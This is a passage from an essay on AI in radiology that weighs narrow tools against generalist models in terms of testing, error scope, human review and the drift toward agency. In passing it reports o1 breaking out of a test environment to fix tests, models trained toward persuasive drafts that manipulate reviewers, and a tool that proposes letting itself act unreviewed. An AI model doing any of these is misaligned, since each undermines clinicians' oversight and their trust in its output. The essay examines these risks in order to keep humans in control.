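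A defender of narrow tools could reply that hospitals can repeat the test themselves. For a narrow tool, they need labelled images for only one question, whereas a model that reports 100 findings could need about 100 times as many positive cases. Resetting the mammography tool's threshold with local images removed most of the extra recalls. Narrow tools are therefore much easier to test, but a maker's test before release isn't enough for either kind of model.

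Drexler relies both on tests of individual products and on developers learning what kinds of surprises to expect as they explore many related systems. Some of this knowledge carries over to generalist models, as it did for collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

### Few kinds of error, but not always local ones

A yes-or-no fracture detector has few kinds of error because it can only answer yes or no, not because its maker tested it or trained it for a single task. A generalist model limited to the same answers has the same kinds of error, so the argument's conclusion does not follow.

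Knowing the possible kinds of error also doesn't reveal which patients they will affect. Aguirre allows for this when he writes that narrow AI can also be defined as AI with predictable scope and behaviour, even if its results can be unpredictable. Under this definition, a chess program won't write letters, but a hospital can't use the definition to predict how often a fracture tool will be wrong. Poor results at new hospitals therefore don't refute his view, although they do show that it leaves out the error rate, which hospitals need to know.

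A fault in a narrow tool doesn't spread to other tasks, as a fault in a foundation model can, but if the tool is popular, the same fault can still affect hundreds of hospitals.

Wide use can also help developers prevent repeated errors, as Drexler illustrates with self-driving cars. If *N* copies of a system send their experience to one developer, who promptly corrects each new error, any particular copy has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering a given error. With 500 hospitals, one would discover the error and the other 499 would avoid it. This could work for both narrow tools and generalist models, but only if someone notices the error, and a missed cancer is much harder to notice than a car crash.

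### Leaving the decision to a person

Karnofsky considers software a tool when a person decides whether to act on its output. But Drexler and Branwen both point out that tools still affect the world through the people who follow their advice. Branwen gives the example of navigation apps, which don't drive anyone's car but can make an area's traffic much worse when drivers follow their directions.

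Branwen also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. The British experiment on automation bias supports this concern, but the readers who used the tool still found more than a third of the cancers it missed, all of which an automatic system would have missed.

This protection does not require a narrow model. A radiologist can reject a sentence in a draft report as well as a box on an image, although a full report takes longer to check. Karnofsky's ideal tool shows its alternatives and their likely consequences, which some narrow tools do not do. The fracture detector described at the start, for example, draws boxes but hides its score. A general-purpose model can list several diagnoses with reasons for each, which looks closer to the ideal, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

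Text also gives a model more scope to persuade. Drexler distinguishes between optimising advice for its overall result, which depends partly on whether the client accepts it, and optimising it for the result if the client accepts it. Suppose radiologists accept a draft worth 10 with 60% probability and a draft worth 8 with 90% probability. Multiplying value by probability gives an overall result of 6 for the first draft and 7.2 for the second. Training for the overall result would therefore favour the worse but more persuasive draft.

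A company that rewarded its model whenever a radiologist signed a draft unchanged would be training it to maximise *a*, regardless of the draft's quality. Drexler warns that competition often favours systems that manipulate people's choices. A tool that draws a box around a suspected fracture has much less room to persuade the radiologist than a model that drafts the report.

### Generality without agency

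Agency here means pursuing an aim by taking actions. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and a system can have either without the other.

| | A person acts on the output | The system acts |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Fracture detector | Self-driving car |
| Many tasks | Model that describes any scan | Model that reads scans, orders tests and writes to patients |

A model that describes any type of scan takes in an image and a question, produces text and stops. Learning to read another type of scan makes it more general but doesn't give it a goal of its own or any way to affect the hospital. It can book tests or send messages only if someone connects it to software that does those things.

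It may be difficult to separate generality from autonomy in practice. Aguirre notes that pushing a system very hard towards autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. He adds that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Branwen points out that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents even though it was trained only to predict text. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests.

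These observations suggest that general-purpose models are easier to turn into agents. If a hospital connected a fracture detector to its booking system, the detector could trigger only the action that a programmer had attached to "fracture present". A general-purpose model with the same connection might use every function of the booking system without further training. A hospital that buys such a model just to describe scans therefore already has much of what it would need to build an agent.

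### Pressure to remove the person

Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up part of a process. If human work takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If human work takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

In the study of report drafting at 12 US hospitals, radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per report with a draft. If the software takes another 10 seconds, making it instantaneous would save only 6% of the total time, whereas removing the radiologist would save 94%. As software gets faster and more accurate, cutting the radiologist's time becomes the obvious way to save more.

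Drexler thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI, because quality matters more than speed in such decisions and a system that could decide well could also suggest good options to a person. This argument is less convincing for routine scans, because hospitals would save wages as well as time by automating the reading. Branwen accepts that regulation and worries about correlated failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

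Branwen also argues that agency makes software more intelligent, but this weakens the case for tool-like AI less than it first appears to. Many of the examples in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* are choices made during computation or training, such as which part of an image to process more closely, and a network can make such choices while outputting only a score. Choosing which data to collect is different, because an X-ray model that could order a CT scan would no longer have to rely on the X-ray alone.

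*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might also recommend its own use as an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, and the best plan may be to let it act. A hospital that asked a generalist model how to clear a backlog of scans could receive a plan in which the model reports the normal ones without review. A manager would still have to approve that plan, but the argument doesn't apply to a fracture detector, because it can't propose plans.

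### Three test cases

Three imaginary systems show which safety features depend on narrowness.

| | Generalist model with one fixed output | 100 narrow tools with an automatic scheduler | General-purpose model that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker can test the task before use | Yes | Each tool, but not every combination | Only in part |
| Few kinds of error | Yes | For each tool, but not the whole system | No |
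| Faults stay within one task | Not if other products share the model | Mostly, unless the scheduler is at fault | No |
| A person decides | Yes | Not if the scheduler can order scans | No |

### A generalist model with one fixed output

Suppose a company adapts a foundation model to report only whether a scan shows a rib fracture, and a radiologist then reads the scan. The model can make only two kinds of error, missing a fracture or reporting one that isn't there, and testing it takes no more cases than testing a narrow tool. As in Drexler's translation example, the model applies broad knowledge to a bounded task. The main loss of safety is that a fault in the foundation model could also affect the company's other products built on it.

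If the company starts from a general-purpose model instead, it can't rely on the prompt to restrict the output. A model told to answer yes or no may still write something else, so ordinary software should check the answer and pass anything unexpected to a person. The company also needs to either keep the patient's notes out of the input or test the model with misleading notes as well.

A fixed output can also prevent a model from rejecting unsuitable images. If it can only answer yes or no, it has to give one of those answers even for a photograph of a cat. The maker could solve this by adding "unsuitable image" as a third answer, and could test that answer too.

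### A hundred narrow tools and a scheduler

Suppose a hospital has 100 narrow tools that have each passed their own test. An automatic scheduler chooses which tools to run on each scan, combines their results and orders follow-up scans.

Aguirre favours combining separate components in ways that people can monitor and understand. Drexler expects modular systems to be easier to test and understand, but he warns that linked services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems.

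A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each tool has a specificity of 99%, the tools' errors are independent, and the scheduler runs all 100 on every scan. The chance that a healthy patient gets at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the scheduler orders another scan after every alarm, and all 100 tools read each new scan, a healthy patient will have 1/0.37, or about 2.7, scans on average. If only ten relevant tools read each scan, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10% and the average to 1.1 scans.

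Every tool in this example meets its specification and none has a goal, but the system repeatedly orders scans that healthy patients don't need. Testing each tool separately would not reveal the problem, but simulating the whole system could.

Because the tools are separate, the hospital can still switch off a faulty one and leave the other 99 running. It could also limit the scheduler to sorting the radiologists' list of unread scans and have a doctor decide on any further tests. The scheduler could still cause harm by putting an urgent case last, but it could no longer send healthy patients for more scans.

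### A model that reads, orders and writes

Suppose a general-purpose model reads a chest X-ray, orders a CT scan and writes to the patient about the result, all without a doctor's approval. Karnofsky would call this model an agent because it carries out the actions it selects. Since the model is already general and autonomous, its developer's liability under Aguirre's proposal would depend largely on how capable it was.

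The maker could test how well the model reads X-rays, but not every letter it might write or every sequence of tests it might order. Mistakes also accumulate over several steps. Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task succeeds about half the time if each step is 97% reliable. If three independent steps are each right 95% of the time, at least one error would affect about 14% of patients.

The steps wouldn't be independent, because one mistake could cause the next. If the model reported a nodule that wasn't there, its letter would become part of the patient's record, and the model might then receive that record as background when it read the CT scan. Its earlier error could then mislead it, as made-up patient histories misled an older model in the picture quizzes described earlier. The error would also be harder to undo than a wrong box on an X-ray, which a doctor can ignore, because the patient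 would already have read that they might have cancer.

Letting the model order the CT scan could still improve its diagnoses by giving it more information. Karnofsky suggests that a tool could instead recommend collecting more data and explain why. People could then stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. A hospital might first have doctors approve every CT scan the model proposed, and later automate the types of request they almost never rejected.

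However, approval records would overstate the model's reliability, just as signed reports can overstate the accuracy of drafts. The hospital would first need other doctors to judge a sample of cases without seeing the model's proposals.
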